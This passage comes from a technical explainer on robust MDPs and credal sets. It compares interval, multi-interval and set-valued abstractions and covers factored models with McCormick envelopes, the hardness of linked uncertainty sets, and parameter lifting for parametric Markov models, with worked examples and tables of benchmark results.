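Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and disturbance cells, the set-valued credal set lies inside the multi-interval one, whatever groups of regions the engineer chooses. Under any distribution that the set-valued model allows, a cell that is certain to lead into a group contributes its whole probability to that group, so the group receives at least its lower limit. A cell that can't lead into the group contributes nothing, so the group receives at most its upper limit. Since this holds for every group, the distribution satisfies all the multi-interval limits. Interval and two-layer models are special cases of multi-interval models, so the result covers them too.

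Smaller credal sets give the adversary fewer options in every round of value iteration. By induction, the set-valued bounds for a fixed policy are at least as tight at every horizon.

The bounds also remain valid. From any starting point in a region, disturbances in each cell move the system to regions on that cell's list with some probabilities, and the adversary can choose those same probabilities.

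The inner problem becomes simpler as well. Let $P(c)$ be the probability of disturbance cell $c$, and let $q_c$ be the set of regions that the cell can reach from $s$ under the chosen action. The adversary sends the whole of $P(c)$ to the worst region in $q_c$, so the upper bound at a state outside the target is

$$\overline V_k(s)=\sum_c P(c)\,\max_{s'\in q_c}\overline V_{k-1}(s').$$

The lower bound uses a minimum instead of the maximum. A multi-interval model requires solving a linear program for every state and action in every round, because the greedy procedure for plain intervals can't handle overlapping groups.

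### How much the groups help in practice

Gracia and Lahijanian compared all four models on two simple vehicle models and on a building with heated rooms. The vehicles had to reach a goal without hitting anything and had no deadline. The rooms had to stay within a safe temperature range for 15 steps under a fixed controller. The table gives the average width over the starting regions, the time to solve the model and the memory to store it.

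| Model | Vehicle in 2 dimensions (5,626 regions) | Vehicle in 3 dimensions (27,001 regions) | Four rooms (20,737 regions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.048; 17 min; 0.58 GB | 0.497; 7 min; 0.55 GB | 0.150; 1 min; 0.20 GB |
| Two-layer | 0.035; 59 min; 0.63 GB | 0.490; 22 min; 0.56 GB | 0.150; 2 min; 0.21 GB |
| Multi-interval | 0.023; 57 min; 0.86 GB | no result in 6 hours; 1.87 GB | 0.102; 110 min; 0.83 GB |
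| Set-valued | 0.020; 4 min; 0.21 GB | 0.260; 24 min; 0.96 GB | 0.021; 7 min; 0.54 GB |

The set-valued model gave the narrowest bounds in every test, and its advantage grew with the number of rooms. Going from two rooms to four widened the interval model's bounds from 0.031 to 0.150, while the set-valued model's bounds widened only from 0.013 to 0.021. The two-layer model hardly helped with the rooms or the three-dimensional vehicle, probably because groups chosen without regard to the dynamics rarely match the places a disturbance cell can lead to.

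Memory use is the main drawback of set-valued models in higher dimensions. A set-valued model stores a list of regions for every disturbance cell, and the lists overlap more as the dimension grows. With four rooms, the set-valued model needed almost three times as much memory as the interval model.

For the two-dimensional vehicle, tighter sets gave narrower bounds in less time than smaller regions did. The interval model with 5,626 regions took 17 minutes and had an average width of 0.048, while the set-valued model reached 0.033 with only 2,026 regions in under two minutes. These times come from the paper's own MATLAB code for all four models. Specialised software would speed up the interval model, and perhaps the set-valued one too.

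For the three-dimensional vehicle, simulations suggest that most of the remaining gap between the bounds lies below the true probability. The set-valued lower and upper bounds averaged 0.71 and 0.96 over 100 randomly chosen starting regions, and the vehicle reached its goal in about 91% of simulated runs.

### Products of independent parts

Group limits work best when the engineer knows the disturbance probabilities. If the transition probabilities have to come from data, independence between the parts of a system can shrink the credal sets instead. For example, two drones in the same airspace may drift in the wind independently. A factored MDP describes each state by several parts, called factors, and multiplies their next-value probabilities to get the probability of the next state. In a robust factored MDP, each factor has its own credal set, and the adversary picks one distribution from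 each set.

Suppose a machine has two sensors and fails if their readings differ. Sensor A reads high with a probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and sensor B independently reads high with a probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. An interval MDP over the four joint outcomes would bound the probability of each outcome by multiplying the sensors' limits. For example, the probability of two high readings would lie between 0.02 and 0.18.

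*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses these numbers to show that multiplying the limits admits impossible distributions. One such distribution gives probability 0.18 to two high readings, 0.14 to a high reading from A alone, 0.24 to a high reading from B alone and 0.44 to two low readings. Each probability is within its multiplied limits, but sensor B reads high with probability 0.42, above its own limit of 0.3.

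Keeping the product exact makes the inner problem harder, because the set of product distributions isn't convex. If we mix equal parts of the distributions for $p=0.2$, $q=0.1$ and for $p=0.6$, $q=0.3$, both sensors read high with probability 0.10. Independent sensors with the same averages, 0.4 and 0.2, would both read high with probability 0.08.

The adversary always has an optimal choice that combines a corner of A's credal set with a corner of B's. With B's distribution fixed, the expected value is linear in A's distribution, so the adversary loses nothing by moving A to a corner, and it can then do the same for B. The sensor example has only four combinations to check, but the number grows quickly in larger problems. The credal set of a factor with ten possible next values can have 252 corners, which gives 63,504 combinations for two such factors and about 16 million for three.

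To avoid listing the corners, Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product $h=pq$ with a new variable and add four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes. One of them follows from the fact that $(p-\underline p)(q-\underline q)$ can't be negative, where $\underline p$ and $\underline q$ are the lower limits:

$$h\ \ge\ p\,\underline q+q\,\underline p-\underline p\,\underline q.$$

The other three come from the remaining pairs of limits in the same way. The inner problem then becomes a linear program over a set that contains every true product distribution, so the bound is valid, though it may be slightly loose.

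Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, apply the greedy procedure to one factor at a time. This in effect lets the adversary choose B's distribution after seeing A's reading, which gives it more freedom than a true product allows. They prove that the result is still never looser than the one from multiplying the limits.

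The methods give the following bounds on the probability that the two sensors disagree.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied limits | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| One factor at a time | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| McCormick envelopes | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| All combinations of corners | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

All four rows assume that the sensors are independent. If both sensors shared a faulty power supply and always gave the same reading, high with probability 0.3, each would still be within its own limits. But they would never disagree, so the true probability would be 0 and every lower bound in the table would be wrong. The engineer therefore has to justify the independence assumption as well as the intervals. When noise is correlated across dimensions, Mathiesen and colleagues can sometimes describe it as a mixture of cases, each with noise that is independent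 across dimensions, and build a product model for each case.

### How much factoring helps over many steps

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the methods on seven benchmarks. In one, an aircraft has to cross a grid without colliding with another aircraft, which manoeuvres as unhelpfully as possible. The researchers let each transition probability of a factor differ from its nominal value by up to a chosen radius, then computed the highest success probability that any policy could guarantee.

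| Radius | Guarantee with McCormick envelopes | Guarantee with multiplied limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.025 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

McCormick envelopes matched the exact answer, to the precision reported, on every benchmark and at every radius tested. Solving the aircraft model at a radius of 0.025 took 44 seconds with McCormick envelopes, 6 seconds with multiplied limits, and 42 minutes by listing all the corners.

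The impossible distributions loosen the bound slightly at small radii and more at larger ones. But at a radius of 0.1, even the exact factored set guarantees almost nothing. With the impossible distributions removed, the adversary can still choose the worst product distribution in the set at each step, and over a whole flight this causes a collision nearly every time.

The savings in data are larger. Schnitzer and colleagues trained an ordinary interval method on a million simulated runs, then counted how many the factored method needed to reach the same guarantee with 99.99% confidence.

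| Benchmark | Guarantee reached | Runs needed with factoring | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | reward of 3.90 | 70,000 | 14 times |
| Aircraft | success probability of 0.50 | 60,000 | 17 times |
| Two agents on a frozen lake | 72.84 steps on average | 16,000 | 63 times |
| Computer network | reward of 35.34 | 13,000 | 77 times |
| Two drones | success probability of 0.07 | 1,300 | 770 times |

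The saving for the drones is less useful than it looks, because a guaranteed success probability of 0.07 is close to vacuous.

Most of the saving probably comes from pooling data. Each drone flies in a space of 125 positions, so the pair has more than 15,000 joint states. The interval method estimates the first drone's drift separately for every position of the second, while the factored method uses every observation of the first drone at a given position, wherever the second one is. Pooling affects only the estimates, since the adversary may still choose a different drift for the same drone at each joint state.

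Factoring saves much less data without pooling. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) learn models of continuous systems and estimate each factor separately in every region. Factoring still reduces the number of intervals that must hold at once, so each can have a lower confidence level, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number. For their vehicle with three factors, 50 cells per factor and nine actions, their formula implies that an interval of a given width needs about 23% fewer samples than without factoring.

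The guarantees improved by more than this would suggest. The vehicle's guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.56 to 0.76 with 5,000 samples for each region and action, and from less than 0.001 to 0.27 with 1,000. Part of the reason is how the method counts observations. The landing point depends on the exact starting point within a region, so each observation becomes a small box of possible landing points. An ordinary interval model counts an observation toward a successor region's lower probability limit only if the whole box fits inside that region in all three dimensions. The factored model checks one dimension at a time, so many more observations count.

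Factored models are also smaller, which lets the engineer use finer regions or more dimensions. With $\kappa$ cells along each of $n$ dimensions, an interval model stores up to $2\kappa^{2n}$ limits per action, and a factored one stores up to $2n\kappa^{n+1}$. Since both kinds of model can leave out impossible transitions, the real savings are smaller than the formulas suggest. For a robot model with four dimensions, Nazeri and colleagues needed 3.4 GB for the factored version and 80 GB for the interval version, which didn't fit on their computer. The factored version guaranteed success with probability 0.87 from 25,000 samples per region and action. Mathiesen and colleagues report guarantees above 0.95 for systems with six and seven dimensions, where earlier methods gave only trivial bounds.

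### What a smaller one-step error buys

Tighter credal sets lower the rate at which the width can grow, but they don't stop it from growing. By the total-variation limit described earlier, the width after $K$ steps is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^K$. Setting this expression equal to a chosen width and solving for $K$ gives the longest horizon over which the limit guarantees that the width won't exceed that value.

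| One-step distance $\varepsilon$ | Steps with width at most 0.1 | Steps with width at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.005 | 21 | 138 |
| 0.001 | 105 | 692 |
| 0.0005 | 210 | 1,385 |

Halving the one-step distance doubles the usable horizon. Keeping the width below 0.1 for 1,000 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0001.

At a fixed horizon, the benefit depends on how wide the bounds already are. Over 1,000 steps, halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the limit from 0.63 to 0.39. When the bounds are already nearly vacuous, as with the possible leak after 5,000 steps, halving $\varepsilon$ has much less effect.

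A modest reduction in one-step error can make little difference over many steps. When Zacchia Lun and colleagues grouped the states of an 11-state chain, their method reduced the one-step error from 0.06 to 0.05, which lowers the error bound after 20 steps from 0.71 to 0.64.

In some systems, halving the one-step error more than doubles the usable horizon. In the random walk described earlier, halving the distance of the limits from 0.5 lets the engineer double the distance to each end, and so quadruple the usable horizon, at the same width. For the possible leak with a lower limit of zero, the horizon only doubles, because the width exactly equals the general limit.

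Adding parts to the system has the opposite effect. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the error in a joint distribution is at most the sum of the errors in its independent factors. If the distributions for each of two drones are within 0.01 of their nominal ones, the joint distribution is within 0.02 of the nominal joint distribution. Adding a second drone, known as precisely as the first, can therefore halve the horizon that this kind of limit supports.

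The four-room experiment gives a rough idea of how much tighter sets help in practice. After 15 steps, the average interval width was 0.150 and the average set-valued width was 0.021. If both kept growing as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^K$, the interval width would reach one half after about 64 steps and the set-valued width after about 490, nearly eight times as many. The real growth may follow a different curve.

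The total-variation limit can't explain this improvement, because it doesn't depend on which successors have similar values. In the example with six regions, both the interval and the set-valued model allow two distributions with no region in common. In the set-valued model, the adversary can send every disturbance cell to an odd-numbered region or every cell to an even-numbered one. The one-step distance is therefore 1 in both models, so the limit is vacuous after a single step. The set-valued bounds are narrower because the adversary can move probability only between neighbouring regions, which often have similar chances of failing.

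When neighbouring regions have very different values, smaller regions may not help. For a set-valued model, $\varepsilon$ is at most the total probability of the disturbance cells that can lead to more than one region. Lowering this bound requires more cells whose possible landing points fit inside a single region. If the dynamics don't bring nearby points closer together, the landing points from a region take up at least as much space as the region itself, so they rarely fit inside another region of the same size. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* proves that, in one such system, the landing points always overlap more than one region and the width stays above 0.9 however fine the grid becomes.

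Some credal sets cannot be tightened any further. In the 300 rounds of heads and tails, each state has only two successors, so an interval for one probability already describes the set exactly. Group limits and factoring would leave the bounds at 0.30 and 0.72, because all the excess width comes from combining choices at different states.

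## Which linked sets change the bound, and why are they hard to compute with?

Only a linked set can remove the excess width that comes from combining choices at different states. But some links don't narrow the bound at all, and the exact bound with a linked set can be very hard to compute.

### What the recursion loses

Backward recursion uses only the bounds at a state's successors, which aren't enough to determine the state's own bound when the set is linked. In the earlier parcel example, exactly one of two warehouses has a fault that destroys the parcel with probability 0.001 per day. The worst-case probability of loss within 5,000 days is 0.993 from either warehouse. But the parcel is sent to one of them at random, and no single model is the worst for both, so the worst-case probability from the start is only 0.497.

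Suppose instead that the warehouses share a design, so that either both have the fault or neither does. The worst case from each warehouse is still 0.993, but the worst case from the start is now also 0.993, because the same model is the worst for both warehouses. The bound at the start has changed while the bounds at the warehouses have not, so no formula that uses only the successors' bounds can be right in both cases.

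The recursion returns 0.993, the bound for the rectangular extension, in both cases. When only one warehouse is faulty, this is twice the true worst case. An exact calculation has to keep track of more than one number per state. For example, it could store the failure probability from each state as a function of the unknown parameters, and find the worst parameters only at the end.

Links also affect which policy is best. In an example by Grand-Clément, one unknown number governs the transitions out of two states, and its worst value at one state is its best value at the other. The best policy in the second state always takes the same action if the system is certain to start there, but takes each of two actions half the time if the system is equally likely to start in either state. Because of the link, the adversary cannot pick the worst value for both states, and the controller can exploit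 this.

### Why only rectangular sets always work

Grand-Clément proves that, for any closed set of transition models, the recursion gives the correct guaranteed value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is rectangular once all mixtures of its models are added.

The proof uses only one step of the process. Each transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ has a cost $U(s,a,s')$, and the starting state and action are random, with every pair having positive probability. The recursion finds the lowest expected cost at each state and action separately and averages the results. A model in the set attains this average only if it has the lowest expected cost at every state and action. If such a model exists for every choice of costs, the linked set and its rectangular extension have the same minimum for every linear cost. Two closed convex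 sets with this property are identical, so the linked set together with its mixtures must already be rectangular.

The recursion can still be exact for some questions about a linked set. For the random walk with one shared up-probability, it gives the exact probability of reaching the top before the bottom. But the theorem guarantees that the recursion fails for some other question about the same walk, such as the expected reward when the walk starts at a random position and earns 1 for moving up from an odd position or down from an even one.

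The theorem must be modified for reachability. Suppose two states $x$ and $y$ both lead to the goal with the same unknown probability $p$ and otherwise to a trap. The set is linked, yet the recursion is exact for every starting distribution, horizon and target set, because the worst $p$ is always the same at $x$ and $y$. The worst $p$ would differ under a cost that rewards reaching the goal from $x$ and penalises reaching it from $y$, but no reachability question about these four states corresponds to such a cost.

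They can express it if the model's state includes the last transition and the model then fails with a known probability that depends on that transition. With these failure probabilities in place of the costs, the one-step proof works for reachability too. Tasks that need memory, such as inspecting two rooms, can create such questions.

A similar theorem holds for policies. A closed convex set always allows a single policy to be best from every starting distribution if and only if it has no links between different states. Such sets are called s-rectangular, and they can still link actions at the same state.

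### Why evaluating a fixed policy can be hard

Suilen and colleagues report that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that finding the worst-case discounted reward of a fixed policy takes polynomial time for convex rectangular sets but is NP-hard for linked sets in general, even convex ones. NP-hard means that a method that solved every case efficiently would also give efficient solutions to many famous problems for which none are known. Rectangular sets that aren't convex can also be hard, because finding the worst distribution in a single nonconvex credal set may be difficult, even though the recursion is still exact.

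These hardness results carry over from discounted rewards to reachability without a deadline. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After each move, let the system stop with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When it stops, let it enter the target with a probability equal to the reward for that move, and otherwise enter a trap. Then

$$\Pr[\text{reach the target}]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[r_t],$$

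where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This is the discounted reward times the constant $1-\gamma$. The engineer knows the stopping probability and the rewards, so the unknown probabilities and their links are the same as before. An efficient method for reachability would therefore also solve the discounted problem.

The translation doesn't work in the other direction, because a reachability problem doesn't always have a fixed chance of stopping at each step. Favourable results for discounted rewards, such as the recursion being exact for some class of sets, must therefore be proved separately for reachability.

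Grand-Clément proves the hardness with a construction by Goh and coauthors, which has a simpler version for reachability with a deadline. A van starts at a depot and moves among $n$ places, including the depot, along a given network of one-way roads. The engineer doesn't know the transition probabilities, but knows that they stay constant and that a fleet spread evenly over the places would stay evenly spread. For each place, the probabilities of moving there from all the places must therefore sum to 1. This requirement is linear, so the set of possible transition probabilities is convex, but it links the transitions out of all the places. The problem is to find the lowest possible probability that the van returns to the depot within $n-1$ steps.

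If some round trip visits every place exactly once, the van may follow it with certainty. It then first returns at step $n$, so the lowest probability is 0.

The converse uses a theorem by Birkhoff, which implies that every allowed model is a weighted average of models that move the van around fixed loops. If the loop through the depot is shorter than $n$ in any of these models, the van follows that loop with positive probability and returns early. The lowest probability can therefore be 0 only if a loop visits all $n$ places. Deciding whether a network has such a loop is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

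With linked sets, it can be NP-hard to tell whether a lower bound is zero, and any method that found the bound to within a factor of two would also answer that question. For an interval MDP, a quick search through the possible transitions is enough to answer it.

Computing the bound is hard for linked sets in general, but not for every linked set. With a single shared parameter, the engineer can often plot the failure probability against it and look for the maximum. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out that a standard hardness proof uses many linear constraints, and argue that it doesn't apply to sets defined by one limit on the total deviation from a nominal model.

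### A short list of candidate models

If the uncertainty set is a finite list of models, evaluating a fixed policy is easy. The engineer solves each model separately, and the lowest and highest results are the exact linked bounds. Suilen and colleagues call such a list a multi-environment MDP and mention robots that may be in one of several possible worlds.

Adding mixtures of the models to the list can change the bound, so the engineer needs a reason to include them. With exactly one faulty warehouse, there are two candidate models, and the parcel is lost within 5,000 days with probability 0.497 in both. An equal mixture of their transition probabilities describes a fault of half the strength in both warehouses, and the parcel is then lost with probability 0.918. For a rectangular set and a dynamic adversary, adding mixtures at each state doesn't change the bound, because the worst average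 is always at a corner of the credal set.

Choosing a policy is much harder than evaluating one. Grand-Clément reports that finding the policy with the best worst case over just two candidate models is NP-hard. This also holds for reachability, by the translation above. Maximising the average result over the two models is also NP-hard, even with a finite horizon.

Linked sets are hard to compute with because the controller can learn as it acts. Suppose a robot faces a door with two buttons, exactly one of which opens it. If the robot presses one button and then the other, it is certain to get through within two presses. The rectangular extension drops the link between the buttons and allows both to be broken, so the probability it can guarantee of getting through is 0 at every horizon.

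In Grand-Clément's version of this problem, the controller faces the same choice repeatedly and earns a reward each time it picks the right action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a total of 2.37. A policy that tries one action at random and remembers the result guarantees 4.29, while a controller that knew the right action from the start would earn 4.74. In larger problems, each observation may give a little information about which model is true. The best action can then depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

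Suilen and colleagues also list results for undiscounted objectives. With two candidate models, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1 in both. When the number of models is unrestricted, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. A planner can also treat which model is true as a hidden part of the state and use standard methods for partially observable MDPs.

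### What the adversary sees before it chooses

A linked set may have no effect on the bound if the adversary is dynamic. Grand-Clément compares three dynamic adversaries that differ in what they see before choosing the next transition probabilities.

Links do not constrain an adversary that sees the current state and action and can switch models at each step. They restrict which distributions can occur together in one model, but only the distribution for the current state and action takes effect at each step. The adversary can therefore choose any distribution that some model in the set assigns to that state and action, so the bounds are those of the rectangular extension. For reachability with a deadline, this follows directly from the backward recursion, without discounting.

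If the adversary sees the state but not the action, links between actions at the same state still matter. Suilen and colleagues give an example that is easy to restate as a reachability problem. One action succeeds with probability $1-q$ and the other with probability $q$, where $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary that sees the action can always hold the probability of success down to 0.1. If it must choose $q$ before seeing the action, a controller that picks an action by tossing a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.5, whatever $q$ is.

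An interval MDP drops this link too, so it guarantees only 0.1. The link makes no difference if the policy is fixed and never randomises, because the adversary then knows the action from the state. Links between different states have no effect on either of these adversaries.

The remaining adversary commits to a complete model before it sees the current state, although it knows the previous state and action. Links between states can then change the bound, but only if the adversary can't predict the current state. In the earlier two-state example, where the system earns a reward for staying put, the adversary always knows where its last move sent the system, so it can hold the reward at 0 by alternating between the two models. The rectangular extension also gives 0, so the link doesn't change the bound for this adversary.

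Counting staying put as reaching the target turns this example into a reachability problem, the two-state loop from Heck and colleagues. The loop reaches the target with probability 1 for every constant $p$. If $p$ can change at every step, the adversary can alternate between $p=1$ and $p=0$ so that the system never reaches the target, even though the two states share the same $p$ at each step.

The parcel example shows how much the bounds depend on predictability. The table gives bounds on the probability of losing the parcel within 5,000 days when exactly one warehouse is faulty each day.

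| What happens to the parcel | The fault never moves | The fault can move, but the adversary places it before seeing where the parcel is | The fault can move, and the adversary sees the parcel first |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in one warehouse | 0.497 to 0.497 | 0.0005 to 0.993 | 0 to 0.993 |
| It goes to a random warehouse every night | 0.918 to 0.918 | 0.918 to 0.918 | 0 to 0.993 |

If the parcel stays put, committing first constrains the adversary only on the first day. After that, the adversary knows where the parcel is and can keep the fault with it or away from it. If the parcel moves at random every night, the adversary has to guess every day, and the chance of loss is 0.0005 per day wherever it puts the fault. The link then removes the bound's entire width, even though the fault can move.

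Grand-Clément computes the bounds for an adversary that commits first by treating the adversary's problem as a partially observable MDP. The backward recursion tracks the adversary's belief, the probability it assigns to each possible current state. He proves that this recursion is exact for discounted rewards. The same argument works for reachability with a deadline, since the recursion ends after a fixed number of steps, but reachability without a deadline needs a separate proof that the values converge to the right bounds. The recursion is also harder to compute than one with a single number per state, because beliefs form a continuous range.

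To use a link between states, an engineer therefore has to explain why the unknown quantity stays constant or why it can't depend on the system's state.

### Links that come from shared factors

Even with a static adversary, some linked sets give the same bounds as their rectangular extensions. An important class is the r-rectangular sets, in which a small number $r$ of unknown distributions, called factors, determine all the transitions. The distribution at each state and action is a mixture of the factors with known weights:

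$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i(s'),\qquad w^i\in\mathcal W^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Each factor $w^i$ can be any distribution in its own set $\mathcal W^i$, whatever the other factors are. The resulting set of transition probabilities is usually linked because the same factor appears at many states.

Suppose a computing job runs in steps, each on a new server or an old one. The next step runs on the new server with probability 0.9 if the last step ran there, and with probability 0.5 if the last step ran on the old server. The probability of losing the job in a step is between 0 and 0.02 on the new server and between 0.05 and 0.15 on the old one. Either server finishes the job with probability 0.1 per step, and otherwise the job continues to another step.

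The same two unknown loss probabilities affect the transitions out of both states, "last on the new server" and "last on the old server". The rectangular extension removes this link and lets the new server's loss probability depend on which server ran the last step. Yet if the last step ran on the new server, the probability of eventually losing the job lies between 0.07 and 0.28 with or without the link.

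The reason is that a factor leads to the same successors with the same probabilities wherever it appears. Let $V(s')$ be the probability of failing from $s'$. The adversary maximises

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\sum_{s'}w^i(s')\,V(s').$$

The inner sum doesn't depend on $s$ or $a$, and the weights are never negative, so the distribution that is worst for a factor at one state is worst for it at every state. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing different distributions at different states. In the rounds of heads and tails, by contrast, a higher $p$ makes failure more likely at one state and less likely at the next.

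Grand-Clément uses this argument to prove that the worst-case discounted reward equals that of the rectangular extension if rewards don't depend on the next state. Reachability meets this condition, because the system can collect its reward of 1 in the target state before moving to a terminal state. But removing the discount takes another step, because the recursion can go wrong when choices tie.

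Another of his constructions closes this gap by adding one state for each factor. The system moves from $s$ to a factor's state with the known weights as probabilities, then to its next state according to that factor's unknown distribution. In the example, the added states are "running on the new server" and "running on the old server". Each unknown distribution now belongs to a single state, so the enlarged model is rectangular. If the factor sets are closed and convex, static and dynamic adversaries give the same bounds on ever reaching the target in such a model. A dynamic adversary can choose a factor's distribution based on the state the system came from, which is exactly the extra freedom that the rectangular extension allows. The linked set and its extension therefore have the same infinite-horizon reachability bounds.

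With a deadline, they still have the same bounds if the adversary is dynamic. If the adversary is static, the linked set may give narrower bounds, because the worst version of a factor can change as the deadline approaches and so may differ between states that the system visits at different times.

The discounted result also holds when the mixing weights are uncertain, as long as they vary independently across state-action pairs. Adding a state for each factor makes this model rectangular too, so the reachability argument still applies.

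The condition on rewards is essential. Suppose a team puts one member on duty each day, drawn from an unknown distribution $p$ that doesn't depend on who was on duty the day before. A handover fails if the two members don't know each other, or if the same person serves twice in a row. The set has only one factor, but whether a handover fails depends on both the old state and the new one. Giving one member more shifts makes failure less likely after a colleague who knows her but more likely after one who doesn't, so no $p$ is the worst or the best at every state.

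By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest possible probability that a handover fails is $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the largest group whose members all know each other. Finding this size is the clique problem, which is NP-hard. Grand-Clément used ChatGPT to find the proof that turns this into a hardness result for sets with a single factor.

This is consistent with the result for reachability. The engineer has to add a failure state to treat a failed handover as reaching a state. Each member's row then sends a different part of $p$ to failure, so the rows are no longer known mixtures of the same factors. The link can then narrow the bounds, but computing them is NP-hard in general.

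## What is gained by tying transitions to shared parameters?

Transition probabilities throughout a model are often linked because they depend on the same few unknown quantities, such as wind strength or a sensor's error rate. The engineer can then write each probability as a formula in these unknowns instead of giving it its own interval. Exact bounds remain hard to compute in general, but a method called parameter lifting can approach them by solving many interval models.

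### Parametric models

In the parametric Markov chains introduced earlier, each transition probability is a formula, here a polynomial, in the parameters $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$. In a parametric MDP the polynomials also depend on the action. Replacing the parameters with numbers gives an ordinary chain or MDP. The engineer usually knows a range for each parameter, so the possible values form a box, the parameter region:

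$$\Theta=[\ell_1,u_1]\times\dots\times[\ell_n,u_n].$$

If a robot's sensor misreads with the same unknown probability in 10,000 states, an interval model has at least 10,000 unknowns and a parametric model has one.

The parameters can also describe a design. A controller that can't tell two states apart has to pick its actions with the same probabilities in both, so these probabilities become shared parameters. Such designs can have a hundred parameters or more.

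Let $V(\theta)$ be the probability of reaching the target. The exact upper bound is the highest value of $V$ over the region. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, explain why deriving a formula for $V$ takes so much computation. For a chain, the formula is a ratio of two polynomials, often of very high degree. For an MDP, the best policy can change from one part of the region to another, and the formula changes with it.

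Deciding whether some parameter value pushes $V$ above a threshold is also hard. It is $\exists\mathbb R$-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Proving that no value does so, the complementary problem, is therefore co-$\exists\mathbb R$-complete, as Heck and colleagues note. For an interval chain, the same check takes polynomial time. The difficulty comes largely from the number of parameters, since a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the formula for $V$ when that number is fixed.

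### Parameter lifting step by step

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the probability of reaching the target is below a threshold for every parameter value in a region. Parameter lifting first replaces each formula with the range of values it takes over the region. The resulting interval model contains every chain the parameters allow. If its upper bound is below the threshold, the proof is complete.

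If the upper bound is too high to prove the claim for a whole region of parameter values, some value in the region may violate the claim, or the bound may be too high only because it ignores that transitions share parameters. The algorithm can test a few individual values, and a single violation disproves the claim. If it finds none, it splits the region into smaller ones and repeats the procedure on each.

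In the earlier example, three events with probabilities $p$, $1-p$ and $q$ occur in a row, and $q$ is at most 0.7. The true maximum probability that all three occur is 0.175, while the interval bound is 0.294. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that this probability is below 0.2. The table starts with Heck and colleagues' first split, at $p=0.4$, and then halves every range that is still inconclusive.

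| Range of $p$ | Interval upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294 | split |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196 | proved |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252 | split |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.210 | split |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.210 | split |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.189 | proved |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.193 | proved |
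| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.193 | proved |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.189 | proved |

The proof takes nine interval chains. Cutting at 0.47 and 0.53 instead of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 reduces this to six, the fewest possible if the first split is at 0.4. The range of $q$ never needs splitting, because a higher $q$ always makes reaching the target more likely.

Splitting the range of $p$ works because it limits how much the adversary can vary $p$ between transitions. In the piece from 0.45 to 0.50, the adversary can still use different values for the first and second events, but they differ by at most 0.05. As the pieces shrink, the adversary comes closer to using a single value everywhere. In the earlier two-state loop, where the interval bounds are 0 and 1 although the system always reaches its target, one split at $p=0.5$ is enough to raise the lower bound to 1. Within each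 half, one of the two states sends the system to the target with probability at least one half on every visit.

The same restriction applies to changes over time. In the earlier four-step example, an adversary that could switch $p$ between visits reduced the lower bound from 0.753 to 0.573. Cutting the range of $p$ into eight pieces of width 0.1 raises the lower bound to 0.73, because the adversary can now change $p$ by at most 0.1 between visits. The upper bound falls from 0.973 to 0.955, close to 0.953, the value when $p$ is fixed.

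### What splitting costs

Most of the splitting is needed near the worst parameter value, where the true probability is closest to the threshold. With well-placed cuts, it takes about 120 pieces to prove an upper bound on the three-event probability that is at most 0.0001 above the true maximum. Reducing that margin to 0.000001 takes about 1,300 pieces, so a margin a hundred times smaller needs about ten times as many.

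Heck and colleagues' results follow the same pattern in models of a randomised protocol with one parameter. Reducing the margin from 0.0001 to 0.00001 roughly tripled the number of regions the algorithm had to check, for example from 2,423 to 7,719.

Longer horizons also need more pieces. The earlier random walk, which moves up with probability $p$ at odd positions and $1-p$ at even ones, has a true width of zero but an interval width of 0.76 when the ends are 50 steps away. Splitting the range of $p$, 0.49 to 0.51, into ten pieces lowers the width to 0.10, and a hundred pieces lower it to 0.01. When the ends are 500 steps away, ten pieces give a width of 0.76, and it takes a hundred to reach 0.10.

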